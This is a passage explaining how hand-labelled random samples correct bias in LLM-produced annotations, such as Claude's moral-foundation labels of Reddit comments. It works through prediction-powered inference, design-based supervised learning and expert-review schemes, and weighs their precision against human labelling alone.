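The sampling probability here is 1,000 / 50,000, or 0.02. If Claude marked a comment and the expert agrees, its corrected value is 0.52 + 0.48 / 0.02 = 24.5. If the expert disagrees, it is 0.52 − 0.52 / 0.02 = −25.5. These values are not meaningful for a single comment, but the average over all comments is right because each hand-labelled comment represents 50 comments. If the predictor had wrongly learned 90% instead of 52%, the hand-labelled comments would correct the average to 52%. Researchers can use the corrected values in a regression, for example to compare political parties.

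In this example, the method lowers the standard error from 0.95 to about 0.73 percentage points, as much as hand-labelling about 700 more comments would. Labelling more comments with Claude would hardly improve the precision, because the size of the hand-labelled sample limits it. Later versions of prediction-powered inference can give the model's labels less weight, which produces a similar gain.

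Both methods need people to label a random sample of comments drawn with known probabilities. If people label only the comments that look difficult, nobody can tell how often the model errs on the rest. A model doesn't have to pass a replacement test to be useful here, since the hand labels correct the estimate for its mistakes. Omar and colleagues note that correction methods can't show whether a model may replace annotators.

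In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections greatly reduced false findings. One method, which selects texts for hand-labelling by how likely the model is to be wrong, cut them to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected estimates are less precise, so they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than estimates that mixed human and model labels without a correction. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions (about 20%) than any method that used a model. This fits the example above, where even a fairly accurate model adds the equivalent of only 700 hand labels.

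Researchers are trying to get more precise estimates from the same hand labels. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025), design-based supervised learning often removed more bias and gave more precise estimates than prediction-powered inference, but its performance varied more between datasets. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recovered much of the lost precision by combining several open models. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can also affect precision. The true-or-false prompts used for moral foundations discard those probabilities.

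All these corrections assume the human labels are correct, which is the main difficulty for emotions and moral concerns. If the 1,000 hand labels came from the average Reddit annotator rather than faultless experts, the estimate would settle at 7.8% instead of 10%, and having equally cautious people label more comments wouldn't change that.

Chew and Williams propose a partial remedy. Two ordinary annotators label the random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone, provided the annotators' labels contained useful information.

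Chew and Williams define the true label in subjective tasks as the label the chosen review procedure would assign, not as an independently verified fact. The researcher therefore has to decide whose reading the estimate should describe before choosing reviewers. A panel of readers can't correct an estimate of what writers felt. A liberal and a conservative expert might move the estimated share of sanctity labels in opposite directions.
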